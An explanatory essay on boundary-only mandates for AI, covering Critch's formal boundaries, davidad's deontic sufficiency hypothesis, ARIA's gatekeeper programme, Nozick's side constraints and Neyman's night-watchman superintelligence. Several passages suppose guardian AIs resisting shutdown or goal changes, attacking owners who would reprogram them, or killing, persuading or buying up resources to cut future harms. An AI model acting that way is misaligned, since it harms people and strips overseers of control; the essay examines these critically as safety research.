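# Boundary-only mandates for AI and the problem of choosing a baseline

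## What a boundary-only mandate is

A boundary-only mandate is a specification that permits or requires a powerful AI system to act only with regard to the boundaries of people and other agents, not their welfare or preferences. A boundary, which some writers call a "membrane", is whatever approximately separates the inside of an agent from the rest of the world in cause and effect, such as a person's skin. An AI that operates under such a mandate is called a guardian.

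The more familiar ambition is to build an AI that makes people's lives go well. If a man refuses treatment for a treatable cancer, such an AI has to judge whether he would be better off treated, how to weigh his refusal against the extra years of life, and whether it may try to change his mind. Its designers must therefore give it an account of well-being that holds for everyone, even in cases they did not foresee. If the account is wrong, the AI will pursue the wrong goal very competently. Even with a correct account, it may still overrule the man for his own good. A guardian does not have to settle these questions, because the tumour is inside the man's boundary and what to do about it is his decision.

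The guardian does not cure anyone either. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad and who built a plan for AI safety partly on this idea, accepts that limitation. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces a passage in which two people explaining the plan report his view that it probably could not stop people dying of cancer, which takes place inside the boundary, but could stop them dying of violence or pandemics, which come from outside. He saw the narrowness of the goal as its merit. In January 2023 he named defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings as his favourite goal for a powerful AI, "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". He also meant it as a stopgap for the years in which a badly built AI could end everything, while people work out something better.

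### Critch's idea of a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In 2023 he defined boundaries more briefly as the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical space or an abstract one such as cyberspace.

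Critch speaks of living systems rather than agents so that the idea covers a person who is not acting with much purpose, or a country whose government is at odds with itself. He also expects boundaries to bend and to let some things through. He insists that a boundary is more than a social norm, because it marks a division that exists in the world and does not depend entirely on the judgement of the system inside it. This is plainly true of the cell, but less plainly true of the fence and the border, which hold largely because people agree to respect them. Critch does allow that some norms exist to maintain separations. In his example, a man called Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent, and the norm gives Alex a procedure for crossing the boundary, which is to ask first.

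A commenter pointed out to Critch that biologists and neuroscientists had written about the boundaries of living things for decades. He replied that the idea had not reached game theory and economics, and that he had set out to fill that gap. Bargaining theory predicts how two parties will divide the gains from a deal, and its best-known solutions start from a "disagreement point", the payoffs that the parties get if the talks fail. The standard axioms determine a person's utility only up to a change of scale and origin (x may become ax + b, for any positive a), much as the same temperature may read 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, so there is no natural zero from which to count gains and losses. In real negotiations the fallback also changes. If someone makes a threat during a business meeting, the other side may call the police instead of simply going home. A fallback stays constant only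 if something protects it, and for many people that protection is a home they can return to. Critch introduced boundaries from the beginning partly to supply a point of comparison, and he suggests that theorists look for boundaries that already exist and use them to set the disagreement point.

His larger claim is that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences. In a later instalment, which the compilation quotes, he explains that he avoids phrases such as "the humans prefer that this boundary be respected" because he does not want to treat a boundary as one more thing people happen to want. He thinks boundaries are a better basis for a working relationship between humanity and AI. His argument is that an outsider can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information passes between two regions, but usually has to infer a preference from behaviour. This is a difference of degree,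 since anyone who can read a program's source code may be able to read its preferences there too.

The difference still matters to a designer, who can locate a person's skin without knowing what the person wants. But preferences may still be needed to tell which crossings are violations. A crossing is any causal influence that passes a boundary other than through the agent's ordinary perception and action, and a violation is a crossing that the mandate counts as wrong. A hug that Alex's boss has agreed to and one he hasn't may involve the same physical movements. They differ in consent, which is hard to describe without mentioning what people want.

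### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022, turned the hope for a small target into a definite conjecture. "Deontic" means having to do with what is required or forbidden, and the conjecture is that a modest list of prohibitions would be enough for safety. He states it about a world-model, which is a mathematical model of how the world develops, and about finite trajectories in that model, each of which is one possible course of events over a limited stretch of time. A feature is a function that gives every trajectory a number. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is then that there exists a set of features f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, which people can understand and whose values all lie in (−∞, 0], that meets two conditions:

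- if all the features are near 0, then, with reasonable confidence, existential safety is highly probable (humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its future);
- it is feasible, with high probability, to bring all of them to 0 with technologies that present science can reach.

No feature can score above zero. Suppose f₁ is minus the number of people killed by force in a year. A year without killings scores 0, and a year with three scores −3. A year without killings in which doctors also cure malaria still scores 0. An AI that keeps such features near zero therefore has no reason to improve anyone's life once the prohibited things have stopped. It also cannot offset a bad score on one feature with a good score on another, because the first condition applies to all of them together.

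The two conditions are in tension. If the only feature on the list were the number of killings, an AI could hold it at zero while people starved. If the list also included the number of smoke molecules that enter strangers' lungs, no technology could hold that number at zero. The hypothesis is that some list lies between these extremes, and the post leaves open what is on it.

Nothing in the wording refers to boundaries. They enter as davidad's best guess about where to find the features. He thought it quite plausible that some natural property Q of trajectories lies strictly between two moral standards, so that

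all principles that humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed target for AI, is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A world that satisfied the first standard would satisfy Q, and in a world that satisfied Q, at least not everybody would be dead. He was optimistic largely because Critch and Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, had worked towards a formal account of boundaries.

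Someone in the comments on the post asked why anyone should want a formal property at all, since people have no formal statement of their wishes in mind and are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. davidad answered that informal judgement is inconsistent, between people and within one person, and that laws, which also try to draw bright lines around definitely bad things, seem to have done a lot to reduce them. He added that Q should also secure a minimum of good things, such as access for everyone to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. This goes beyond boundaries as most people would understand them, and the example includes a comparison with the past.

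### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

The hypothesis was one of four on which davidad based the Open Agency Architecture. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* uses "open agency" for an arrangement in which people guide AI systems that plan and carry out work on their behalf, as opposed to a single opaque agent. Davidad's design also divides the work. Some AI services build the world-model from scientific data, under human review, and others help people express what they want in the model's formal language. A planner searches for policies that satisfy those preferences well, a bargaining procedure picks one that is fair to the different stakeholders, and the stakeholders decide whether to deploy it. Before deployment, a verification algorithm checks that the policy meets the safety requirements. The founding coalition might also limit the policy to a set number of decades.

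The other three hypotheses concern whether people can build and understand a good enough world-model, whether the verification can be done, and whether a time limit stops an AI from permanently locking in its results. davidad thought that if any of the four were false, the team would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This looks optimistic for the deontic hypothesis. Verification can rule out misbehaviour only as the written requirements define it, so a feature that everybody forgot to list would not cause a proof to fail. Human reviewers would have to notice that it was missing.

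In 2024 the design became a publicly funded research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs speculative science. The programme's first thesis, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to work out the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and let that AI operate only within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the wider family of such approaches as having a formal safety specification, a world model and a verifier. ARIA did not adopt a boundary-only mandate. It planned demonstrations such as balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, and the gatekeeper could in principle enforce any specification people can write down. By May 2026, when Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had cancelled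 the programme's machine-learning strand, moved the £18 million meant for it into mathematical tools and put cybersecurity first. It made these changes because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

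### Policies, counterfactuals and baselines

A specification is a formal statement of which behaviour, or which results, are acceptable. Dalrymple gives a sample, which in slightly simplified notation runs:

P( for some person v: v is harmed under AIController, and v is not harmed under DoNothing ) < 10⁻⁴

AIController stands for a policy, a complete rule for what the AI will do in every situation it may meet. DoNothing is the null action, the option the designer labels "do nothing". To check the specification, one draws random values for everything unknown, such as the weather or the timing of faults, and runs the world-model twice on the same draw, once with the AI's policy and once with the null action. The second run is a counterfactual, showing what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently and everything else had been the same. A draw counts against the AI if at least one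 person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The specification requires that fewer than a hundred draws in a million count against the AI.

Suppose the AI controls an electricity grid in a heatwave. In one draw, it cuts off a district to save the rest of the network, and a woman there who depends on a ventilator dies. This draw does not count, because under the null action the whole grid would have failed and she would have died anyway. In another draw, the AI makes the same cut and she dies, but under the null action her district would have kept its power and two hundred people in the next district would have died. This draw counts because she would have lived. The specification gives the AI no credit for saving the two hundred, and it never requires the AI to rescue anyone from a harm that would have happened anyway. In this respect it resembles a boundary-only mandate.

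A baseline is the state or course of events to which one compares the result of the AI's conduct. In the sample specification it is the counterfactual under the null action, and Ammann still describes harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual" as a typical thing to limit. But a baseline can also be a past state of the world, as in davidad's remark about people's previous standard of living. The features in his hypothesis, by contrast, are used to score the whole course of events, whoever caused it. davidad made one exception in a footnote. For a fixed period after deployment, while the AI is still building planetary-scale infrastructure, only the counterfactual impact of its own actions on the features would count. Its score during that period would therefore depend on how the designers had defined doing nothing.

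For a grid controller, "null action" might mean leaving every switch as it was or handing over to human engineers. If the engineers would have kept the woman's ventilator running, the first draw counts against the AI, even though the AI has done the same thing. A commenter on the compilation imagined a harsher case, in which an AI automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run their civilisation without it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Although the AI has touched nobody, it has caused a catastrophe compared with the week before, but it has made no difference compared with a null action of standing idle from the day it stopped. A rule against intervening was attractive because it seems to need no theory of what is good for people, but it may still need a chosen point of comparison.

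## Respecting boundaries oneself and guarding them for others

The interviewer in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) sums up davidad's plan in two steps: locate the important boundaries in the world, then "somehow protect them". Protecting them can mean at least three different things:

- under an abstaining mandate, the AI never violates a boundary itself;
- under a minimising mandate, the AI keeps violations by anyone, itself included, as low as it can;
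- under a policing mandate, the AI stops violations by others, but only the kinds on a list.

Suppose a man is about to poison a city's water, and the only way to stop him in time is to break into his house. If breaking in counts as a violation, an abstaining guardian stays outside and thousands of people die. A minimising guardian breaks in, and it would also break into an innocent neighbour's house if that prevented enough violations. A policing guardian acts if mass poisoning is on its list, but the list must also include rules for what it may do to the man and to the neighbour.

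davidad's own writings call for more than one of these. In 2023 he proposed keeping very capable AI in a box and taking from it only plans that provably respect people's natural boundaries, which amounts to an abstaining mandate for the plans. But he also wanted an AI that would defend people against attack, and an AI that merely abstains can stand by during a war.

### Nozick's side constraints

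The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between abstaining and minimising in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the night-watchman state. Such a state only protects its citizens from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does a few similar jobs. According to Ludwig von Mises in *Liberalism* (1927), the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle used the name to ridicule the liberal idea of government.

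Nozick compares the minimal state with an even smaller "ultraminimal" state, which claims a monopoly on force (except in immediate self-defence) but protects only the people who buy its protection. Someone who favours the ultraminimal state seems to contradict himself. He thinks rights matter so much that the state may do nothing except protect them, yet he leaves the rights of people who cannot pay unprotected.

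Nozick replies that the accusation treats a concern for rights as a goal. On that view, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", one tries to minimize the total violations of rights in society, weighted by how serious they are. This can require violating somebody's rights. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning their homes, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the punishment would prevent enough killing, a utilitarian of rights has to carry it out.

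A side constraint forbids an agent to do something even to prevent others from doing more of it. The agent may still have a goal, but it must choose the best way to reach it from among the actions that do not violate the constraint. The official may reason with the mob or call in more police, but he may not punish the innocent man. On this view, the defender of the ultraminimal state is consistent if forcing people to pay for others' protection violates their rights, failing to protect people does not, and the monopoly on force is not itself a violation. Nozick adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

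He bases the constraint on the fact that people are separate. A man who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more later, and he is the one who benefits. When a society sacrifices one person for others, that person gets nothing in return, and there is no larger being whose gain makes up for his loss. AI designers might want a constraint for a more practical reason. An official who may punish an innocent person whenever he predicts that a riot would otherwise do more harm is only as safe as his predictions are accurate, and the same would be true of an AI guardian.

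A programmer could try to write the constraint into the AI's goal by giving the AI's own violations infinite negative weight, so that no number of violations prevented elsewhere could outweigh them. Nozick considers this kind of weighting in a footnote and calls it gimmicky, partly because the goal must then contain the phrase "my doing something". It also works badly under uncertainty, because an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a violation has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as an action that is certain to cause one. The AI would have no reason to prefer the safer action.

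Nozick also leaves aside whether a side constraint may give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". A guardian's designers cannot do the same, because they want it mainly to prevent catastrophes. Nozick thinks you may use force against an innocent person who poses a threat, such as a man someone has thrown down a well at you. But he leaves open what defenders may do to innocent people who are merely in the way, as when an aggressor straps them to the front of his tanks so that nobody can hit the tanks without hitting them. He says that any view built on non-aggression must eventually answer such questions. Most of them arise for a policing guardian but not for an abstaining one, which never uses force.

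### davidad's formula for a night watchman

In August 2022 davidad described a "night watchman Singleton", an AI for the period after the most dangerous years of AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single agency that has the final say over the whole world. This one would only secure basic safety for its citizens, who might include AIs. Everyone could then have an AI of their own, because the watchman would prevent them from going to war. davidad accepted that one failure of the watchman could ruin everything. He later added that it must be able to make credible threats of force, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.

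He also gave it a utility function, which is the minimum, over all citizens, of how far anyone has violated their boundaries and how far they fall short of a baseline of access to natural resources. Let bᵢ be citizen i's score for boundaries and rᵢ the score for resources, where 0 is the best possible score and anything worse is negative. The function is then

U = minᵢ min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

The world's score is the lowest score that any citizen has on either measure, boundaries or resources. The resource term extends the watchman's job beyond protecting boundaries, since a drought can leave a farmer short of water even though nobody has crossed his boundary. It also requires someone to decide what the baseline is. The boundary term does not record who committed a violation, so the mandate is to minimise violations, whoever commits them.

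Even so, minimising the worst violation differs from minimising the total. Suppose that three citizens, Ann, Ben and Carla, all have enough resources, and that the guardian must choose between two policies:

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Policy Y | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

davidad's minimum prefers Y, because nobody does worse than −2. The sum, which is the utilitarianism of rights, prefers X, because the total damage is half as large. A side constraint gives no answer until one knows which of these violations are the guardian's own. Suppose that under X the guardian locks up Ann, who is innocent, to satisfy a gang, and under Y it leaves her alone and the gang robs all three. The constraint rules out X. Now suppose instead that under X a burglar beats Ann, and under Y the guardian prevents the beating by secretly searching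 all three homes. The constraint rules out Y, although the scores have not changed.

If the guardian judges an outcome by its minimum score, the number of people searched makes no difference. Suppose a search scores −2 and a beating −3. The guardian should then search every home on Earth to prevent one beating. If it adds the scores instead, it should refuse to search even two homes, because −4 is worse than −3.

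The minimum has a worse consequence in the case it was meant for. If being killed scores −10 and nothing scores lower, a world in which one person is killed scores −10, and so does a world in which everyone is. If the watchman cannot prevent one particular murder, the formula gives it no reason to prevent any other. Economists' standard repair, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on. This would separate one murder from extinction, but it would still rank Y above X and favour searching every home. davidad gave the formula in a short series of Twitter posts, so it is fairer to read it as a sketch than as a finished design.

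### Neyman's list of duties

A policing mandate avoids some of these results because the designers decide in advance what the guardian will deal with. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) offers the fullest version. Neyman learned after writing it that Drexler and Dalrymple had discussed much the same idea in 2022. He imagines that the United States and China are racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, and that it will arrive within a year or two. Researchers have largely learned how to make AIs do as intended. The leading powers then agree to build a watchman whose job is to keep the peace.

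The watchman's central duties are to stop countries from invading one another, to stop large-scale catastrophes such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus, and to stop anything that would take away its power to do so. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would leave small crimes, including single murders, to the ordinary police. A murderer violates a boundary as plainly as an army does, so the duties are chosen by the scale of the violation as well as its kind. They also depend on what the powers will agree to in a treaty. Neyman says, with regret, that China might agree only if the treaty made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan.

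Some further duties follow from the central ones. A rival superintelligence could defeat the watchman, so the watchman must prevent or audit any training run that might produce one. Countries would resent a permanent limit on their own AIs, so the watchman must keep improving itself in order to raise the limit safely. This takes resources, which Neyman suggests it could earn in the world economy. It must also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except by a procedure agreed in advance. But an inspector who enters a company's building to audit a training run may well cross a boundary, even though the company has not yet crossed anyone's by training a model there. The case for preventing or auditing training runs therefore rests on violations that the new AI might commit later.

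The duties about lock-in, space and negotiation have another purpose, to keep humanity's choices open. Lock-in means making some arrangement permanent, and Neyman's main example is a dictatorship that AI keeps in power. Dictators imprison people, so preventing such a dictatorship protects personal boundaries, but the watchman may have to cross a national border to do it. Nozick wrote that nations, unlike individuals, contain people whom outsiders might legitimately defend. A commenter on Neyman's post asked who could intervene if a state brutally oppressed its own citizens. The list covers genocide, but whether it covers lesser oppression is a matter of interpretation.

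A boundary is harder to find in the case of space. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had given up its claims in Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks people today should reject such a treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving away. So if Singapore bought a large part of the universe and sent probes to settle it, the watchman should stop them. A probe that lands on an empty planet enters nobody's body, home or country, so the objection must be that future people are owed a share. One commenter thought the duty unnecessary, since other countries would by now ignore a claim from 1700. That may be true of a claim on paper, but probes that had already arrived would be harder to ignore.

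The watchman would also prevent underhanded bargaining. In Neyman's example, the United States tells Muslim countries to sign a deal or it will draw pictures of Muhammad. People would see the pictures through ordinary sight, so the pictures would not cross a boundary as defined so far. The threat itself is wrong, and to forbid it the watchman needs an account of which threats are unfair. The commenter who thought the space duty unnecessary also objected to this one, arguing that nearly all negotiation uses some kind of leverage and that few countries would give it up.

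For unclear cases, Neyman suggests a panel of people, or an instruction for the watchman to work out either what a named panel would agree on or what bargain between the world powers would be fair in proportion to their strength. Such a bargain could leave a weak country's boundary with very little protection. The watchman is meant to be temporary in principle, since the major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

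### How guarding leads to surveillance

To prevent a violation, a guardian has to find out about it in time. An army gathering at a border is easy to see from outside, but a person growing a virus in a spare room is not, and everything he does before releasing it takes place inside his own boundary. Neyman wants surveillance to be "minimally intrusive" and guesses that watching for bioterrorism will not be very hard, but he gives no method.

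Giving the guardian fewer duties may not reduce surveillance much. One commenter proposed a guardian that would look only for weapons that copy themselves, such as engineered germs. It could search widely because its operators would erase everything from its memory except its official report, which nobody can do with a human inspector. Another commenter answered that people would have little reason to believe the operators' promise to erase it, and that later governments would want the same access for other purposes. Even this guardian would have to look into any building where someone could make such a weapon, so the amount of surveillance depends less on the number of duties than on how small and private the preparations can be.

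A minimising guardian would have to go further than one with Neyman's list. It has no reason to ignore a single murder, and under davidad's formula it can improve its score only by preventing the worst violation in the world. It would also have to count its own searches as violations, which might restrain it, but only if the formula added violations together. A policing guardian has no such restraint unless its designers also give it an abstaining rule.

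Some of Neyman's readers thought that a monopoly on force, control over AI and space, and enough surveillance to prevent surprise attacks together came close to a world dictatorship. He hopes to avoid this by keeping the watchman's role small, and he also considers a weaker watchman that would rely on diplomacy. This version would be far less frightening, but it could not stop a country that refused to listen.

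### Can an AI that follows rules still be dangerous?

An AI that only abstains may avoid these difficulties and still be unsafe. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that even strict moral rules would not make a powerful AI safe. Deontological theories require or forbid some kinds of act for reasons other than how good their results are. D'Alessandro's examples are thought experiments about an AI that acts on such a theory without the common sense that stops most people from following a principle when the results would be disastrous.

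Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same extent. A child who is born will have both pains and pleasures. If causing the pains counts as harm, and the pleasures are not vastly greater, then it is wrong to have the child. The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion from the claim that most lives are very bad, but this version does not need that claim. (A related argument, the paralysis argument, would forbid almost all action.)

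An AI that accepted the conclusion might refuse to help anyone have children. But suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, and so to create perhaps 10²³ people or more. If its rule is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it may decide to kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now before they can use it that way. Several philosophers defend a duty to violate a few rights today to avoid violating more oneself later.

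The same reasoning applies to an abstaining guardian, whatever its view of having children. Suppose it expects its owners to reprogram it next year for an invasion. It lets them do so if its rule is "do not violate a boundary now", but it might attack them first if its rule is "keep the total of your own violations as low as possible". Under the second rule, it might also attack anyone who planned to copy it, if it regards copies of itself as itself. An abstaining mandate must therefore apply to each action separately, or it becomes a minimising mandate that counts only the AI's own violations.

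D'Alessandro also considers an AI that wants fewer wrongs in the world but will not commit any to achieve this. It could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a few leaders who could sway or coerce everyone else. It could also buy up much of what civilisation depends on and refuse to sell it cheaply, so that few people could afford a family. These cases are more worrying for a boundary-only mandate than the killing, because killing is an obvious violation, while argument works through ordinary perception and a sale has the seller's consent. A minimising guardian would even have a motive to act this way, because no citizen can score above zero. Having fewer people therefore never lowers the minimum or the sum of the scores, and a world without people has no violations.

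Some of the argument does not carry over so easily, because a person who does not exist yet has no boundary to cross. D'Alessandro thinks that libertarian deontology, which starts from self-ownership, may escape some of these problems, since creating a person need not mean using that person. But he doubts that it is safe, because it is unclear how it could stop a hobbyist from making a deadly virus in a garage while still protecting a strong right to be left alone.

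In the comments on an online draft of the paper, D'Alessandro said that boundary-based proposals had much in common with this libertarian tradition, and he invited Critch and davidad to explain their versions. davidad replied that his phrase "night watchman" certainly came from Nozick's concept, but his reply did not address the dangerous cases. Elsewhere he has suggested a filter that could reject any proposed action that isolated AI supervisors of roughly human ability would understand as a meaningful message. This might prevent harmful persuasion, but it would also stop Neyman's watchman from warning Russia before destroying the weapons.

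D'Alessandro finds another danger in theories that do not add up harms to different people. The philosopher John Taurek held that a million deaths are no worse than one, because nobody suffers a million deaths. davidad's minimum likewise gives one murder and extinction the same score. Some philosophers who reject adding up harms would choose between two groups by a lottery weighted by their size. If the choice were between losing everyone and losing half of humanity, that lottery would have a one-in-three chance of resulting in extinction.

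Adding an absolute ban on catastrophic harm as a remedy would leave the AI unable to act if the ban covered any chance of such harm, because almost every action has some tiny chance of causing it. Designers could limit the probability instead, but the AI would have no guidance when every option exceeded the limit, even if one option would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone. Dalrymple's sample specification avoids this problem by comparing the AI with the null action, but because the null action can never do worse than itself, the specification always permits doing nothing, even when that lets everyone die.

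## Defining a boundary mathematically

Whether a guardian abstains, minimises or polices, it needs a test for when something has crossed a boundary. Critch proposes one in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He defines a living system by four properties:

- (a) it is a part of the world;
- (b) it has a boundary that approximately separates, in cause and effect, an interior from the rest of the world;
- (c) some features of the boundary carry influence outward, and others carry it inward;
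- (d) the boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep these four properties in existence.

He uses the first three to measure, in bits, how much a boundary leaks. The fourth connects this leakage to the system's ability to make its own decisions.

### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch starts with the complete state of the world at time t, written Wₜ. This is the actual state of the world, not someone's simplified picture of it. The world changes in steps as a Markov chain, which means the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. Critch deliberately leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics because he doubts that they would make the idea useless.

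He then splits every state into four parts. For a woman reading by a lamp, they might be:

- the viscera V, which are her interior, such as her brain and other organs;
- the passive boundary P, the part of her boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the pattern of light on her retinas, which serves as her perceptions;
- the active boundary A, the part that her viscera mainly control, such as the movements of her hands, which serves as her actions;
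- the environment E, which is everything else, including the lamp, the book, other people and any AI.

The four parts must cover everything in the world without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space. From one step to the next, each part may influence itself and the others, with four exceptions:

- E may not directly affect V (the lamp changes her brain only through her senses);
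- E may not directly affect A (nothing outside her moves her hands for her);
- V may not directly affect E (her thoughts change the room only through her actions);
- V may not directly affect P (to see something else, she has to turn her head or move the lamp).

No real boundary meets these conditions exactly, since viruses get in and brains give off faint electrical signals. Critch therefore calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know their values, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. Critch's version is directed because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence.

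### Measuring the leak

Suppose you know the woman's viscera, actions and perceptions at this moment, and you want to predict her viscera and actions at the next. If her boundary is perfect, learning the state of the rest of the world won't improve your prediction, because you already know everything that can affect her next step. Her boundary is imperfect if, for example, a gas she cannot smell is seeping into her lungs, because knowing about the gas improves your prediction.

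Conditional mutual information measures this improvement. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another, when you already know a third. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H stands for average uncertainty, or entropy, then

I(X ; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

The first term is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows Z, and the second is what remains when that person also learns Y. Critch's two measures are

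Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Agg is a way of combining the time steps, such as the average or the maximum. Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through the woman's perceptions. Exfiltration is influence that gets out without passing through her actions, so it measures a loss of privacy. A scanner that reads her thoughts causes exfiltration, but a camera that films her hands does not, because her movements are part of A.

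A very simple creature shows how the numbers behave. At every step it perceives a 0 or a 1, and its inside copies what it perceives. But with probability q, it copies an independent fair coin in the environment instead. Write H(x) for the entropy of an event that has probability x, which is −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x). The infiltration at each step is then

H(q/2) − H(q)/2

For an observer who knows only the perception, the inside differs from it with probability q/2, because this happens only when the creature copies the coin and the coin differs from the perception. This gives the first term. An observer who also sees the coin has no uncertainty when the coin and the perception match, which happens half the time. When they differ, the observer does not know which one the creature will copy, so the uncertainty is H(q).

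| Probability q of copying the coin | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 |

At q = 1 the coin controls the creature completely, and infiltration reaches 1 bit, which is all that one coin toss can supply.

The amount of infiltration does not measure harm. A coin flip could decide whether a person hums a tune or dies, and the infiltration would be the same. The method of aggregation also makes a large difference. A guardian that uses averages might overlook a murder, because if 1 bit leaks in a single step out of a million, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is a millionth of a bit.

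The length of the time steps can also change the result, though Critch does not think it is crucial. If a step lasts a thousandth of a second, the light from a newspaper reaches the woman's eyes in one step and affects her brain in a later one, so it passes through P. If a step lasts an hour, she may read the whole newspaper between one state and the next. The headlines are then in E at the start of the hour and in V at the end, but P at the start contains no trace of them, so ordinary reading counts as infiltration.

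A more serious difficulty is that infiltration does not measure predictable influence. If the fair coin is replaced with one that has heads on both sides, then at q = 1 the environment still determines the creature's inside, but infiltration is zero, because nobody learns anything by looking at a coin that always lands heads. Likewise, a poisoner who puts the same dose in the water in every history that φ allows adds nothing to infiltration.

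The result therefore depends on which histories φ contains. For a related reason, one researcher gave up a plan to apply the measure to Lenia, a simulated world in which blob-like patterns glide about. If φ contains only histories in which a glider drifts through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing up that world have low infiltration, because nothing tests them. If φ also contains histories with bullets for the glider to dodge, the arbitrary boundaries no longer have low infiltration, but somebody has to choose the bullets. The researcher concluded that φ should come from the mechanisms that operate in a world, and that a better way to test a boundary would be to intervene by changing something outside it and watching whether the inside changes.

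Critch suspects, though he calls the idea speculation, that very different creatures would tend to adopt respect for boundaries as a norm, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to all of them. They do, but two creatures would still have to agree on φ, the time steps and the aggregation to get the same number.

### Decision rules

To explain what it means for a system to decide something, Critch introduces a decision rule, a function r that takes the present V, A and P and returns a probability for each possible V and A at the next step. The rule does not take the environment as an input, although in the real world the next V and A may depend on all four parts.

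A description error measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they agree. One of Critch's examples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, from relying on the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones.

If a rule r describes a system perfectly, infiltration must be zero. In that case, r gives the true probabilities of the next V and A without using E. Learning E cannot improve the prediction, so the conditional mutual information is zero at every step.

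For the creature with the coin, the rule "copy the perception" has no error at q = 0. At q = 0.1, no rule fits perfectly. The best rule keeps the perception with probability 0.95 and reverses it with probability 0.05, and its average Kullback–Leibler error is 0.05 bits, which equals the infiltration. With this measure of error, the smallest error that any rule can achieve at a given step always equals the infiltration at that step. Infiltration is therefore the part of a system's behaviour that no decision rule of its own can account for, which is a good reason to connect it with autonomy.

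A system can have a low error and still make unwise decisions. For example, a gambler who always bets his wages on red follows a very predictable rule. The fourth property in Critch's definition is that the rule should continue to describe the system. If a rule fits well over a whole period, the boundary has stayed fairly intact and the system's own choices have not destroyed it. A man who walks off a cliff fails this condition because his decision rule describes him only until he lands.

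Critch calls the matching rule for the surroundings a situation rule. It predicts the next P and E from the present A, P and E, and can be perfect only if exfiltration is zero. It continues to fit only if the environment remains hospitable enough for the system to survive.

Critch does not treat every crossing as a violation, because a system may open its boundary by its own decision rule. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language summary of his model, defines boundary violations less cautiously, as infiltration across human Markov blankets.

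### Moving agents and blurred edges

Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, once thought that Markov blankets could not define an agent's boundary, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and it contains a grasshopper that will hop left or right depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables, so it stays the same whichever way the grasshopper hops. If it encloses both landing places, it also encloses empty air, and if it encloses only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be, it no longer contains the grasshopper after it hops. A stone that lies still doesn't raise this problem, but nearly everything people would call an agent moves in response to its surroundings.

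A model could include a variable for the grasshopper itself, wherever it is, but anyone who can build that model has already located the grasshopper and doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

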